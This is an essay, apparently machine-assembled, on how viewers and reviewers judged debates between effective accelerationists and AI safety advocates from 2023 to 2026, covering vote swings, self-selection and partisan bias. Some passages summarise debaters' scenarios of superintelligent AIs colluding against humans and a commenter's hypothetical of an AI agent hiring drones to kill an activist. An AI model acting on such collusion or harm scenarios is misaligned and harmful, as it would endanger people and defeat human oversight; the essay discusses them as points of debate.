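# How audiences judged the winners of debates between effective accelerationists and AI safety advocates

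## The debates and what it means to win one

Since 2023, effective accelerationists, who support fast AI development, and people who share some of their views have debated AI safety advocates, who warn of catastrophe. In podcasts, livestreams and live audio rooms, they have argued over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity and whether anyone should slow its development. Viewers have then argued about who won, mostly without agreeing on what winning means, and hardly anyone has measured who won.

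### The two camps

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that holds that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible with little central restraint. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the computing start-up Extropic and posts as "Beff Jezos". He explained the movement's origin in a live audio discussion on Twitter (now X), transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon said that a physicist who dwells on the heat death of the universe can become a nihilist, and that understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence was the way out. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a sceptical post from spring 2026 on the forum LessWrong, finds some substance in Verdon's mixture of machine learning, thermodynamics and economics, but asks whether e/acc was ever more than a demand for an unregulated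 technology industry. The podcaster Liron Shapira, an opponent of e/acc, is harsher in *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), where he says the movement treats faster technology as always the best bet, so that AI doom would be an "illegal exception to the rule".

An AI safety advocate here means someone who argues in public that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that its development needs restraint or safeguards. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent of these advocates, called for a shutdown of advanced AI development in *Time* magazine in 2023. Opponents call them "doomers" or "decels" (for decelerationists). The crypto podcast Bankless listed interviews with Yudkowsky and others under "The Decels" in its notes to an episode with Verdon.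 These labels exaggerate how much the camps disagree about technology in general. In the notes to an episode of his podcast, Doom Debates (2026), Shapira calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist who makes an exception for superintelligence.

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Guests on Doom Debates have given figures from 2.6% to 99%, but the number depends heavily on the date and the definition of doom. *Doom Debates!* (Shapira, 2026) lists the science educator Justin Helps at 70% by 2100 and, in a chapter heading for the same episode, at 5% by 2040. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira asked the accelerationist blogger lumpenspace for a figure and got two. Lumpenspace's answer was close to zero if doom means a universe with nothing of value in it, and perhaps 30% if it means a universe without biological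 humans, which lumpenspace did not mind. Shapira, who defines doom as everyone being dead, gives a figure of about 50% by 2050. A viewer who reports a higher P(doom) after a debate may therefore think catastrophe is more likely than before, or may only be using a different date or definition.

### Six debates from 2023 to 2026

| Debate | Date | Host and format | Moderator's leaning | Formal vote |
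|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky | 15 August 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast; live video on YouTube and Twitter | Dwarkesh Patel had earlier said that doom seemed unlikely | None reported |
| George Hotz and Liron Shapira | 2023 | Live audio room on X | None on record | None reported |
| Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy | 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk; podcast of more than two and a half hours | The channel professes to seek diverse views | None reported |
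| Guillaume Verdon and Vitalik Buterin | March 2026 | a16z crypto; podcast with two hosts | The parent firm leans towards acceleration | None reported |
| Liron Shapira and lumpenspace | Released 7 May 2026 | Doom Debates; video call of about an hour | Shapira was both host and safety advocate | None reported |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and "47F" | Released 5 May 2026 | Shapira's personal YouTube channel; recorded, not live | Shapira shares Yudkowsky's alarm | None reported |

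Most of the hosts already knew the dispute. Dwarkesh Patel had interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours in *Eliezer Yudkowsky* before moderating his debate with Hotz. Patel still thought doom unlikely after the interview, though the episode notes concede that Yudkowsky explained why this was wrong. Machine Learning Street Talk, an AI podcast, said it sought diverse views in *Connor Leahy*, a companion episode to its debate between Leahy and Verdon. But it promoted the debate itself as a fight, titling it *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* and billing Leahy as the world's second-most famous doomer.

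The a16z crypto show belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen took part in the 2023 audio discussion with Verdon. The firm probably sympathizes with Verdon's side. But its guest on the other side was the founder of Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, and a crypto investor has little reason to treat him badly.

Shapira's position is the most openly partisan. The stated mission of Doom Debates is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction" from AI and to build the social infrastructure for good debate, and these aims can conflict. The terms of the Yudkowsky debate partly addressed this. Shapira (2026) explained beforehand in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* that an anonymous challenger, 47F for short, had put $10,000 into escrow for Yudkowsky and that both debaters had accepted Shapira as host. Yudkowsky would receive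 the money just for taking part, so neither debater had a cash prize that depended on the verdict. 47F still predicted that Shapira would refuse to post the recording, but it came out on 5 May.

Of the accelerationist speakers, only Verdon clearly represents e/acc as a movement. Hotz, a hacker and entrepreneur, shares its doubts about sudden catastrophe. According to the summary attached to Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), his main claim is that a rapid explosion of AI capabilities is unlikely, which someone can believe without wanting everything to go faster. Lumpenspace declined Shapira's label "Team Beff Jezos" and chose "Team Intelligence", saying that intelligence and evolution mattered more than thermodynamics. Shapira's show presents 47F as the director of an AI lab, which does not make 47F a member of e/acc.

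Buterin fits neither camp well. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* sets Verdon's e/acc against Buterin's "d/acc", which also favours acceleration, but a more careful kind that avoids concentrated power and loss of control. The agenda included open source software, decentralisation and whether to slow AI down. A viewer who thought Buterin won might have come away keener on open hardware but not on a pause, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical safety advocate would have fared.

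Two other debates more directly pitted e/acc against its critics. On the podcast Moment of Zen, Verdon and the pseudonymous co-founder Bayeslord debated AI safety with Nathan Labenz and others. In September 2023, Shapira debated Verdon, Bayeslord and several of their allies for nearly four hours in an audio room on X. People in this scene also judge each other over debates that never took place. Shapira, for example, has since described Verdon as "too chicken" for a rematch.

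### Five things that winning can mean

Someone who thinks that Leahy beat Verdon may mean only that Leahy debated better. Such a performance verdict need not involve any change of belief about the question being debated. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, for instance, is by a viewer who leaned towards e/acc in practice but still complained, an hour in, that Verdon was bouncing around direct questions. A speaker may also perform well without addressing the main disagreement. Daniel Miessler's *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023) objects that such debates rarely isolate a point of dispute and stay with it until the speakers have resolved it.

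Formal debating contests often use a different standard, the net swing, which is the change in one side's share of the vote between a ballot before the debate and one after it. The swing measures only the net effect of persuasion. If ten people switch sides in each direction, the net swing is zero even though twenty people have changed their answers.

To find those twenty, an organiser has to link each person's two ballots. This gives the gross change, the share of people who changed their answer in either direction. Gross change can still miss a lot, because a yes-or-no question records only the people who switch answers. Someone whose P(doom) falls from 90% to 60% would probably vote the same way both times. The lumpenspace debate is also hard to score because much of it was about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans. A viewer could come away thinking replacement more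 likely but minding it less, and a ballot on "AI risk" would not clearly show whether that counts for Shapira or for lumpenspace.

A debate can also bring wider attention to a cause. On 1 May 2026, days before Yudkowsky and 47F debated on camera, Shapira noticed that the announcement was bringing in new followers. That is already a gain for someone who wants to make the public aware of extinction risk, and a poor performance in the debate might not cancel it. A young movement gains in the same way when its founder gets three hours on a popular podcast.

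Finally, a debater can win by being right, which doesn't depend on the audience's judgment and can take a long time to become clear. Even humanity's survival to 2050 would not refute Shapira's 50% estimate, which also allows a 50% chance of survival. Narrower claims are easier to check but may settle less than they seem to. Yudkowsky told Hotz that even a gradual advance in AI could be an existential danger, so Hotz could be right about the speed of progress but wrong about the risk.

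These results can favour different debaters, as a hypothetical example shows. Ada and Ben debate whether advanced AI is an existential risk in front of 100 people, with Ada arguing that it is. Before the debate, 60 people agree with Ada and 40 with Ben. Afterwards, 56 agree with Ada and 44 with Ben, a net swing of four points to Ben. Twelve people have moved to Ben's side and eight to Ada's, so the gross change is 20%, five times the net swing. When the organisers ask who debated better, 70 of the 100 choose Ada. A clip of her closing speech then reaches two million people, and her campaign's mailing list doubles. Ben wins on the swing and persuaded more people in the room, while Ada wins on performance and attention. None of these results shows whether AI is an existential risk.

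### Who gets counted

Any tally of viewers' opinions also depends on who is watching. People decide for themselves whether to watch, vote or comment, and this self-selection distorts the result. Patel opened the Hotz and Yudkowsky debate without introductions, because the audience already knew who the two men were. That was probably true, and it means the audience was very different from the general public. Shapira pointed out the same problem during the livestream of 1 May, when the show's producer wanted to ask the people in the chat whether the Yudkowsky debate should go out live. Shapira replied that they were "a biased sample", because people who had joined a livestream obviously liked livestreams.

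The same distortion affects opt-in polls, which are answered by whoever sees them and chooses to vote. For a representative sample, the pollster first defines a population, such as all adults in a country, then selects people from it by a method meant to make the sample resemble the whole, and usually corrects for groups that respond too rarely. Refusals still cause problems, but the pollster knows which population the sample is supposed to represent. For a poll on X, people can only guess the population from the account that posted it.

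A larger online poll does not correct for differences in who chooses to vote. Suppose that 300 people in a community of 1,000 are worried about AI, and that 40% of them vote in the poll, compared with 10% of the other 700. The poll gets 120 votes from worried people and 70 from the rest, so it shows a 63% majority for a view that 30% of the community holds. In a community of a million with the same proportions and voting rates, the poll would get 190,000 votes and the result would still be 63%.

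Self-selection matters less when the same volunteers vote before and after a debate, because the two votes can show whether those volunteers changed their minds, even if they don't represent the wider public. But most of these debates had no formal vote. The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, on whether AI poses an existential threat, did poll its audience twice, but its speakers were AI researchers, and none was an e/acc leader. The evidence on who won the six debates in the table is therefore indirect, and comes largely from reviews, comments and informal polls in which viewers chose to take part. In reviews and comments, viewers mostly judged how well the speakers performed. View counts measure attention, and they are the only record of viewers whose opinions shifted slightly but who posted nothing.

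## Reviews by commentators and viewers

Written reviews give reasons, unlike votes and view counts, and some reviewers also say what they believed before watching. Most reviews of these debates appeared on LessWrong, where many readers already worry about AI. Supporters of e/acc seem to have written almost none, and journalists and academics only slightly more. So it is easy to find reviewers who thought the safety advocate had the better arguments, but surprisingly many of them thought the advocate debated badly.

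### Verdon and Leahy

The most detailed review of the 2024 debate came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took about eighty timestamped notes. He was not neutral, as he had already written a post criticizing Verdon and his followers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an interview from around the time of the 2023 Munk Debate, he also said that for over a decade he had expected AI to turn out badly unless people actively prevented it.

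Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it was a good debate in a fair setting. He described three versions of Verdon. The first was reasonable and held views close to Mowshowitz's own on how the world works. The second was civil but kept moving between modest claims and much stronger ones. The third was Beff Jezos, Verdon's combative persona on X, which he did not adopt in the debate.

This is a generous verdict from an opponent, but Mowshowitz seems to have judged which of Verdon's statements were reasonable partly by how much he agreed with them. He wrote that he, Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar models of the world, with a few differences that change the important decisions. An e/acc supporter might think Verdon's bolder statements were the ones worth hearing.

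Despite the earlier goodwill, Verdon later accused Leahy on X of grandstanding and of calling for violence. During the debate, Leahy had talked about force while arguing that society must set limits on competition. Mowshowitz read the passage as a description of the social contract, in which people give up violence against each other and the state enforces the rules. He thought the remark was a tactical mistake but not a threat, and pointed out that Verdon had treated it as a mistake at the time without seeming alarmed. A LessWrong commenter who otherwise defended Leahy was embarrassed by his "headshot comment", probably part of the same passage. The commenter doubted that Leahy had meant a threat but thought it rude to say anything that an opponent could take for one. Because both critics were on Leahy's side, their agreement that he had blundered is better evidence of a mistake than Verdon's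 complaint.

The viewer who complained that Verdon was bouncing around direct questions wrote a very different review. Unlike nearly all the other reviewers, this viewer stated a position at the start. The viewer thought AI might one day threaten humanity's existence but was nowhere near doing so, and that safety research was therefore valuable but not urgent. The viewer stood between the two camps, somewhat closer to e/acc in practice, and hoped to hear a good new argument against developing AI at full speed.

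According to the viewer, Leahy took about two hours and forty minutes to offer any direct argument about AI risk. He then compared technological progress to rolling dice repeatedly without ever removing the bad faces, so that eventually a roll is fatal. The viewer thought that both men had performed poorly and that Leahy's behaviour embarrassed the AI safety movement. The debate did not change the viewer's opinion of the risk, but it made the viewer more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority.

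The commenter who had been embarrassed by the headshot remark replied that Leahy was "just correct about everything he said, full stop". This commenter was a self-described fan of Leahy and already knew his arguments. Mowshowitz praised the moderator for staying out of the way, but the fan thought he should have stepped in. The exchange between the viewer and the fan is useful because they went through the debate passage by passage and read the same passages in opposite ways.

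One of these passages was about the "false vacuum". In some physical theories, empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, and a collapse to a lower state would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, meaning energy available for work. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want the vacuum to collapse. The viewer called this bad faith. On this reading, Leahy was pushing Verdon's goal to an absurd extreme, a trick that works against any goal. The same trick would commit anyone who wants to stop AI progress to wanting human extinction, since extinction would also stop it.

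The fan thought the question was sincere. Verdon seemed to treat growth as the definition of good rather than as a means to an end, so it was fair to ask him about growth that kills everyone. The fan also pointed out that pushing a goal to its limit is exactly what Leahy expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to do.

A third commenter agreed that Leahy had performed very poorly but still thought the question was fair, because Verdon grounds his philosophy in physics, particularly the Crooks fluctuation theorem. The theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of its reverse, and the ratio grows exponentially with the entropy that the process produces. People who say they value growth usually allow for sensible exceptions. The theorem has no exceptions for disasters, so someone who bases a philosophy on it has to explain where the exceptions come from.

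The viewer and the fan also disagreed about Leahy's shout that Verdon had no plan. Verdon had accepted that society should improve its institutions but thought it was far too early to do so. When Leahy asked when the right time would be, Verdon said only that it was not now. The viewer would have given much the same answer, and compared Leahy's demand to planning for overpopulation on Mars. The fan instead compared the situation to a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, and thought nobody sensible would ignore it until it arrived. The fan also expected AI to leave much less time and carry much worse odds.

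Each analogy works if its premise is true. If AI improves gradually and leaves time to stop, Leahy was shouting down a sensible answer, but if the danger is close and nobody gets a second try, Verdon had dodged the most important question in the debate. The two reviewers judge Leahy's performance differently mostly because they disagree about AI. The viewer noticed this, and complained that Leahy had assumed his conclusion and that the fan had no reason to mind because he already shared it.

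Leahy has defended his method on X. He likes to begin with a conditional question, such as whether someone who believed artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) to be dangerous would agree that nobody should open-source it. If the opponent says no, arguing about the danger is pointless, because even proof of it would not change the opponent's mind about open-sourcing. If the opponent says yes, the two can move on to whether AGI is in fact dangerous. This is a sensible way to find a disagreement in private, but in public it depends on quick answers, and Leahy admitted that an opponent who takes twenty minutes over a yes-or-no question can use up the debate's time. Judging by the viewer's review, someone who doesn't already know Leahy's position may also hear two hours of hypotheticals about fighter-jet blueprints and vacuum collapse without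 learning what he is afraid of.

Another safety-minded commenter thought that Verdon had won, "even though his arguments sucked". This commenter didn't agree with Verdon any more than before, but thought the debate had been emotionally lopsided and that other LessWrong readers couldn't see this. They wanted a debater with more experience of setting a serious tone against a hostile opponent, and suggested the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Leahy's fan asked for evidence and said that praise from Verdon's supporters in the YouTube comments would not show how a neutral person saw the debate. That is true, but neither commenter cited a neutral viewer.

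### Hotz and Yudkowsky

Hotz, writing under his online name geohot (2023), described the 2023 debate the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He did not claim victory and was glad that he and Yudkowsky had found an empirical disagreement. They disagreed about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world could not. He knew researchers had proved that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's source code, but said that source code was the last thing he would show to someone he was negotiating with.

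Hotz was pleased to find this disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with Miessler's complaint that such debates produce mostly heated argument because nobody isolates the point at issue. Mowshowitz's notes suggest that both could be right. The prisoner's dilemma came up after about 50 minutes, but Hotz only called it the crux of the whole debate after 84 minutes, with about six left.

The reviewers also disagreed about whether the crux was AIs' ability to trust each other. AIs that can't do so may be unable to unite against humans. Mowshowitz, who reviewed this debate too, thought that AIs could probably solve the problem, and that a war among superintelligent AIs would in any case lead to a future without people. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* objected that AIs that betray each other need not be friendly to humans, and added that AIs might still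 negotiate better than people do, even if they can't make unbreakable pacts.

Another LessWrong post, *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, is more sympathetic to Hotz. It accepts that the question is critical and argues that humans might be able to play rival AIs off against each other, using powerful AI tools that have no persistent memory or contact with the outside world and so have little opportunity to join a revolt. A commenter replied that the smarter AIs would be more likely to play humans off against each other. The commenter also called both men's central arguments weak, but was relying on the post's summary of the debate.

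The author also tried to check Hotz's estimate that AIs seeking resources would take about a thousand years to turn to humans, because they would use up the rest of the solar system first. The author started from the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of material that humans use today and assumed that robots would double their equipment every five years. On that basis, the author calculated that the robots would need 649 years to use up the Moon, Mars, Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt, which total about 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg. But that total is only about 1.3 billion times the starting mass, which is about 30 doublings, or 150 years. The mistake makes Hotz's estimate seem more accurate than it should. A single error doesn't prove bias, though a reviewer who doubted Hotz might have been quicker to check the figure.

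Mowshowitz thought that the first half of the debate went well and that the second half got worse as it went on. Hotz chose most of the topics and usually moved on once Yudkowsky had answered, even in the few cases where the answer was not fully convincing and Hotz could have pressed harder. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky's defence held up more often than not, but he criticised Yudkowsky for insisting that AIs would cooperate with each other and not with humans. He suspected that many people besides Hotz found this hard to believe, and he thought the case that AI is dangerous did not need it.

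Mowshowitz also complained about the burden of proof, saying Hotz seemed to think that breaking any link in Yudkowsky's chain of events would show that humanity was safe. Yudkowsky replied that some of the links, including a sudden explosion of capabilities, were not necessary for doom. One commenter compared Yudkowsky's position to explaining general relativity to beginners while an opponent interrupts to quibble, after which the audience votes on whether the theory is true. Another thought Hotz's approach was legitimate because the most extreme scenario needs several things to be true together, such as an AI with stable goals, rapid self-improvement and the means to kill everyone, so refuting one of them refutes that scenario.

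The second reader is right about a scenario that needs every one of its steps, but refuting it doesn't rule out other routes to catastrophe or smaller disasters. A viewer could reasonably give the debate to Hotz if they think Yudkowsky had to defend one particular story, or to Yudkowsky if they think Hotz had to show that the danger is small.

Miessler gave the clearest verdict. He thought Hotz lost, largely because it was hard to tell what Hotz was arguing. As Miessler reconstructed it, Hotz's argument was that AI will improve slowly enough for people to prepare defences, including AIs of their own. Miessler rejected this because the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken only a few years. He found Yudkowsky's case compelling and frightening, and was especially impressed by Yudkowsky's answer on why AIs would develop goals of their own.

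Miessler's one reservation was that dangerous AI would probably fail visibly before it succeeded. He imagined an AI agent that hires a swarm of drones to kill an activist, followed by copycat attacks and a worldwide crackdown. He hoped early disasters like this would buy some time. Hotz had made a fairly similar argument, which Miessler had just rejected. Miessler didn't record what he believed before watching, so it's unclear from his review whether Yudkowsky persuaded him or he would have preferred Yudkowsky anyway.

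*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* is a review by a viewer who was clearly already worried about AI. The viewer agreed with Hotz that timing matters but thought he wrongly treated uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive as a reason to think it is many decades away. Nothing Hotz said changed the viewer's assessment of the risk. But the viewer also thought Yudkowsky had argued without much skill and did not expect him to have changed Hotz's mind.

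Hotz persuaded at least one commenter on LessWrong, who had expected AGI within one to three years. Something in the last half hour of the debate changed the commenter's mind, and by the end they agreed with Hotz and moved their estimate closer to ten years. Another commenter agreed with Hotz on the broader argument but sided with Yudkowsky on a technical point about the brain's energy efficiency. The first comment is a rare report of a changed belief, although a person who expects AGI in ten years can still expect it to be catastrophic.

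Shapira remembers people judging Hotz more favorably than most of these reviewers did. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to a group of content creators on 2 February 2026, Shapira (2026) recalled that "a bunch of people" had doubted whether Yudkowsky made his case well and had felt that Hotz won. When Shapira debated Hotz a couple of weeks later, people told Shapira that he had won, and some thought he had done better than Yudkowsky. He told the story to explain why he went on to start a debate show.

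Shapira is an interested party, and he was speaking more than two years after the event about people he did not name. Those who congratulated him were probably mostly his own followers. He admires Yudkowsky and has spent thousands of hours studying his posts, which gives some credibility to what he said about Yudkowsky, but a defeat for Yudkowsky also makes Shapira's own success more impressive. Written reviews of the debate between Hotz and Shapira are hard to find, so this recollection is most of the evidence on how people received it.

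### Buterin and Verdon

The 2026 debate drew few reviews. Crypto news sites mostly reported what the two men had said. Coinlive, for example, reported Buterin's view that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. The host, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), liked the debate enough to rerun it on its main podcast on 9 April, as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The same page links to "The Case Against an AI Pause", an episode with the debate's moderator, Eddy Lazzarin, which gives some idea of his own leaning but not of who won.

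The fullest assessment is *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, an analysis from the crypto site Coincu that names no winner. It finds a serious gap in each position. Buterin wants decentralised technology to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a handful of organisations can afford them, and a blockchain doesn't change that. Verdon expects competition to spread power around, but the internet did so only for a while before a few large platforms concentrated it again. The article concludes that decentralised tools could help with identity checks and audits of AI models but not with access to computing power.

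The article usefully compares two political positions, but it is hardly a review of a debate. It credits its account of the exchange to another outlet, ChainCatcher, and draws heavily on what Buterin and the e/acc movement have argued elsewhere. It does not discuss who answered questions well or dodged them, and focuses mainly on what the dispute means for Ethereum and for investors in AI-related crypto projects.

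Reviews from committed e/acc supporters and from safety advocates are even harder to find. Perhaps neither side felt it had much at stake. Many LessWrong readers cared how Leahy and Yudkowsky performed because they saw both men as representing their cause. Buterin belongs to neither camp, so a safety advocate who hopes for a pause might not have seen his victory as a win for their side.

### Was any reviewer neutral?

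A reviewer might be neutral by having no opinion about AI risk, or by having one and still holding both debaters to the same standard. None of the reviewers discussed here clearly lacked an opinion. The viewer between the camps came closest, but had already decided that the danger was distant, which determined their reaction to the argument about plans. Holding both sides to the same standard is harder to see from outside, and the best sign of it is a verdict against the reviewer's own side.

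| Reviewer | Debate | Position beforehand, where stated or implied | View of the arguments | View of the performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Verdon and Leahy | Expected AI to go badly by default; critic of e/acc | Verdon wrong on central points | Good and fair debate; no winner named |
| Viewer between the camps | Verdon and Leahy | Danger possible but distant; nearer e/acc in practice | Leahy assumed his conclusion | Both poor, Leahy worse |
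| Fan of Leahy | Verdon and Leahy | Very worried about AI | Leahy right throughout | Verdon evasive; Leahy did what he could |
| Commenter who suggested Bengio | Verdon and Leahy | Safety-minded | Verdon's arguments bad | Verdon won |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Hotz and Yudkowsky | As above | Yudkowsky's defence mostly held | Good first half, worse second half |
| Miessler | Hotz and Yudkowsky | Not recorded | Yudkowsky compelling | Hotz lost |
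| *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* | Hotz and Yudkowsky | Worried about AI | Hotz unconvincing | Yudkowsky lacked skill |
| *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* | Hotz and Yudkowsky | Not recorded | Leans towards Hotz | Both very knowledgeable; no winner named |
| Commenter who had expected AGI in one to three years | Hotz and Yudkowsky | AGI very close | Agreed with Hotz by the end | Not given |
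| *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* | Buterin and Verdon | None stated; crypto outlet | Gaps on both sides | Not given |

Four of these reviewers were clearly worried about AI beforehand: Mowshowitz, Leahy's fan, the commenter who suggested Bengio and the viewer who found Hotz unconvincing. All four preferred the safety advocate's arguments, but they agreed much less about performance. One thought Verdon had won, another thought Yudkowsky had argued without much skill, and only Leahy's fan gave the safety advocate nearly full marks. In this small group, prior belief predicts who a reviewer thought was right much better than it predicts who they thought debated well.

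Polls on American presidential debates offer a comparison with far better samples. After Kamala Harris debated Donald Trump in September 2024, CNN polled registered voters who had watched, and 63% said that Harris had done better, against 37% for Trump. Of Harris's supporters, 96% said that she had done better, while 69% of Trump's supporters said that he had. If half of the viewers had supported each candidate, guessing that every viewer chose their own candidate would have been right about five times in six.

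Allegiance therefore strongly predicts viewers' verdicts, but it doesn't explain who won. In an evenly divided room of 100 people, perfect loyalty would produce a tie. With CNN's figures, Harris gets about 48 votes from her own 50 supporters and about 15 from Trump's, and those 15 make her the winner. In June, CNN's viewers had judged Trump the winner over Joe Biden by 67% to 33%. Party loyalties can't have changed enough in eleven weeks to explain that reversal, so many viewers must have been responding to what they saw.

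By the same figures, if only Harris's supporters had published their opinions, a reader would have thought that 96% of viewers believed she won the debate, when the real figure was 63%. LessWrong posts could mislead readers in the same way about who had the better arguments, because e/acc supporters wrote so few reviews. The closest thing to an e/acc review of the debate between Verdon and Leahy is Verdon's own complaint that Leahy was grandstanding.

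None of this proves that the safety-minded reviewers were biased. They may have preferred Leahy's arguments because those arguments are better, and the same arguments may have made them worry about AI in the first place. A partisan and a fair judge who agrees with one side can write identical reviews. Telling them apart would require hiding the speakers' identities, or asking people who had not yet formed an opinion for their views before and after the debate.

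For now, the most informative verdicts are those given reluctantly. Mowshowitz did not want to make Verdon look reasonable, and the commenter who thought Verdon had won was not happy about it. Even these verdicts deserve slightly less weight, because people often judge their own side's debater more harshly. They notice when he leaves out an argument they know he should have made.

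## Comment sections

More people comment on a debate than review it, but research suggests that commenters differ from the viewers who stay silent, and that comments can change what other viewers think. People discussed the May 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and 47F on YouTube, Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote a lot about clothes, manners and motives and very little about AI.

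### A debate that began with a forfeit

47F, who describes himself as the director of an AI lab, had spent weeks on X accusing Yudkowsky of backing out. He had also offered $5,000 for an opponent, and Shapira had volunteered before 47F secured Yudkowsky for $10,000. According to Shapira, Yudkowsky wanted challengers to have a way to show they were serious and thought $10,000 was a good threshold, but didn't need the money.

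The payment failed as a test of seriousness. 47F opened by announcing that he had forfeited and lost and that the debate was over, but the two men talked for about another fifty minutes. 47F said he was afraid for his safety and demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against AI researchers. His fear had some basis, since someone had recently thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky disavowed violence several times, but 47F still held him responsible for any that might follow. 47F also thought that paying Yudkowsky would let him restrict Yudkowsky's statements about AI as "trade libel", meaning false statements that damage a business.

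They did sometimes argue about AI. 47F said that the future is unpredictable, so Yudkowsky shouldn't make confident predictions about it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but anyone can confidently predict that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, he thinks, nobody can say which strange goal a superintelligence will end up with, but people would survive under very few of the possible goals. The analogy answers 47F's general point about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that goals that spare humanity are as rare as winning tickets, and 47F could have challenged him on that.

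47F also claimed that researchers understand what happens inside large language models, which Yudkowsky denied. When 47F pointed out that Yudkowsky had oversimplified the models' calculations, Yudkowsky conceded the mistake. On several other points, 47F told viewers to "ask your clanker", using a slang term for an AI assistant. One viewer did, and the AI model's answer supported Yudkowsky.

47F shouted and swore, and he and Yudkowsky interrupted each other. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit with a hat and goggles. 47F had asked beforehand to keep his camera off, so viewers could probably judge only Yudkowsky's clothes.

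### Reactions on four sites

Shapira and his producer discussed the response in a livestream on 8 May, three days after the recording came out. They spent about seven minutes on YouTube comments, under the heading "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", which quotes one of them. The quoted comment doesn't name a winner or make clear who was unhinged. They also spent six minutes on why Yudkowsky had worn steampunk, and similar amounts of time on 47F's legal theory and on what the programme calls Shapira's "Jerry Springer moment", after an American talk show known for fights between guests. None of the headings about the debate mentions an argument over AI risk.

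On Substack, one essayist criticised Yudkowsky for not taking the event seriously and for acting as a politician rather than a scientist. The essayist compared him with the physicist Sean Carroll, who debated Eric Weinstein on Piers Morgan's show in 2025. According to the essayist, Carroll assumed the audience would not understand the physics, so he set out to establish his authority and then used it to dismiss Weinstein. The essayist thought Carroll looked like the winner only to people who couldn't follow the subject, and suggested that a layperson who wants to know which expert is honest should find a trusted beginner in the field and watch what questions the beginner asks.

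The comparison fits this debate badly, because Yudkowsky explained the lottery analogy to the audience, while 47F sent viewers elsewhere for explanations. It does raise a problem with relying on an audience's verdict, since a debater can win by seeming authoritative to people who can't check the claims.

Several of the essay's readers objected along these lines. One asked whether the essayist had listened to the debate at all, since 47F had arrived with at least four nicknames ready and an obvious intention to preach. This reader thought Yudkowsky had correctly judged what sort of conversation it would be and had still behaved much more seriously than his opponent. Another reader, who had heard only the audio, had roughly the opposite impression to the essayist's. This reader thought 47F never meant to hold a real debate, and that Yudkowsky could have had a serious conversation in any hat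 if 47F had wanted one. The essayist liked this description and replied that the event had been two political figures fighting, a milder charge than the essay's.

47F also had a defender, who thought that Yudkowsky's rhetoric had put AI researchers in danger by making them out to be worse than Hitler, and that he should expect them to push back. In the commenter's view, 47F was speaking to the world and trying to dethrone Yudkowsky, so anyone who scored the event as a debate had misunderstood it. If so, the forfeit did not hurt 47F.

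The harshest criticism of Yudkowsky came from his own side, in *Please Be Serious*, a LessWrong post by someone who thinks AI is an existential risk. The post was prompted by his debate with 47F and ends with a plea that he stop making public appearances. The author accepts that Yudkowsky may have looked sane next to 47F but thinks he should not have taken part, because well-known people protect their reputations by choosing their opponents carefully. The author also objects to his clothes and his lack of a high-school diploma, finds him uncharismatic, and would like him to keep to writing.

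The same plea appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Please Be Serious* received two comments. The first commenter disliked the tone but agreed that Yudkowsky needed to work on his public appearances. However, the commenter based this on an interview on Ezra Klein's show, where Yudkowsky had seemed to them unprepared and defensive. The second commenter, apparently the author, defended the tone.

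### Manner, good faith and argument

These reactions concern the speakers' manner (such as dress, shouting and charisma), their good faith (whether either man wanted a real debate) or, in a few cases, the argument over AI. Comments on manner are the most common, especially on LessWrong, while good faith comes up more in the Substack replies. The comments on the debate between Verdon and Leahy included much more argument, perhaps because those speakers had offered more of it.

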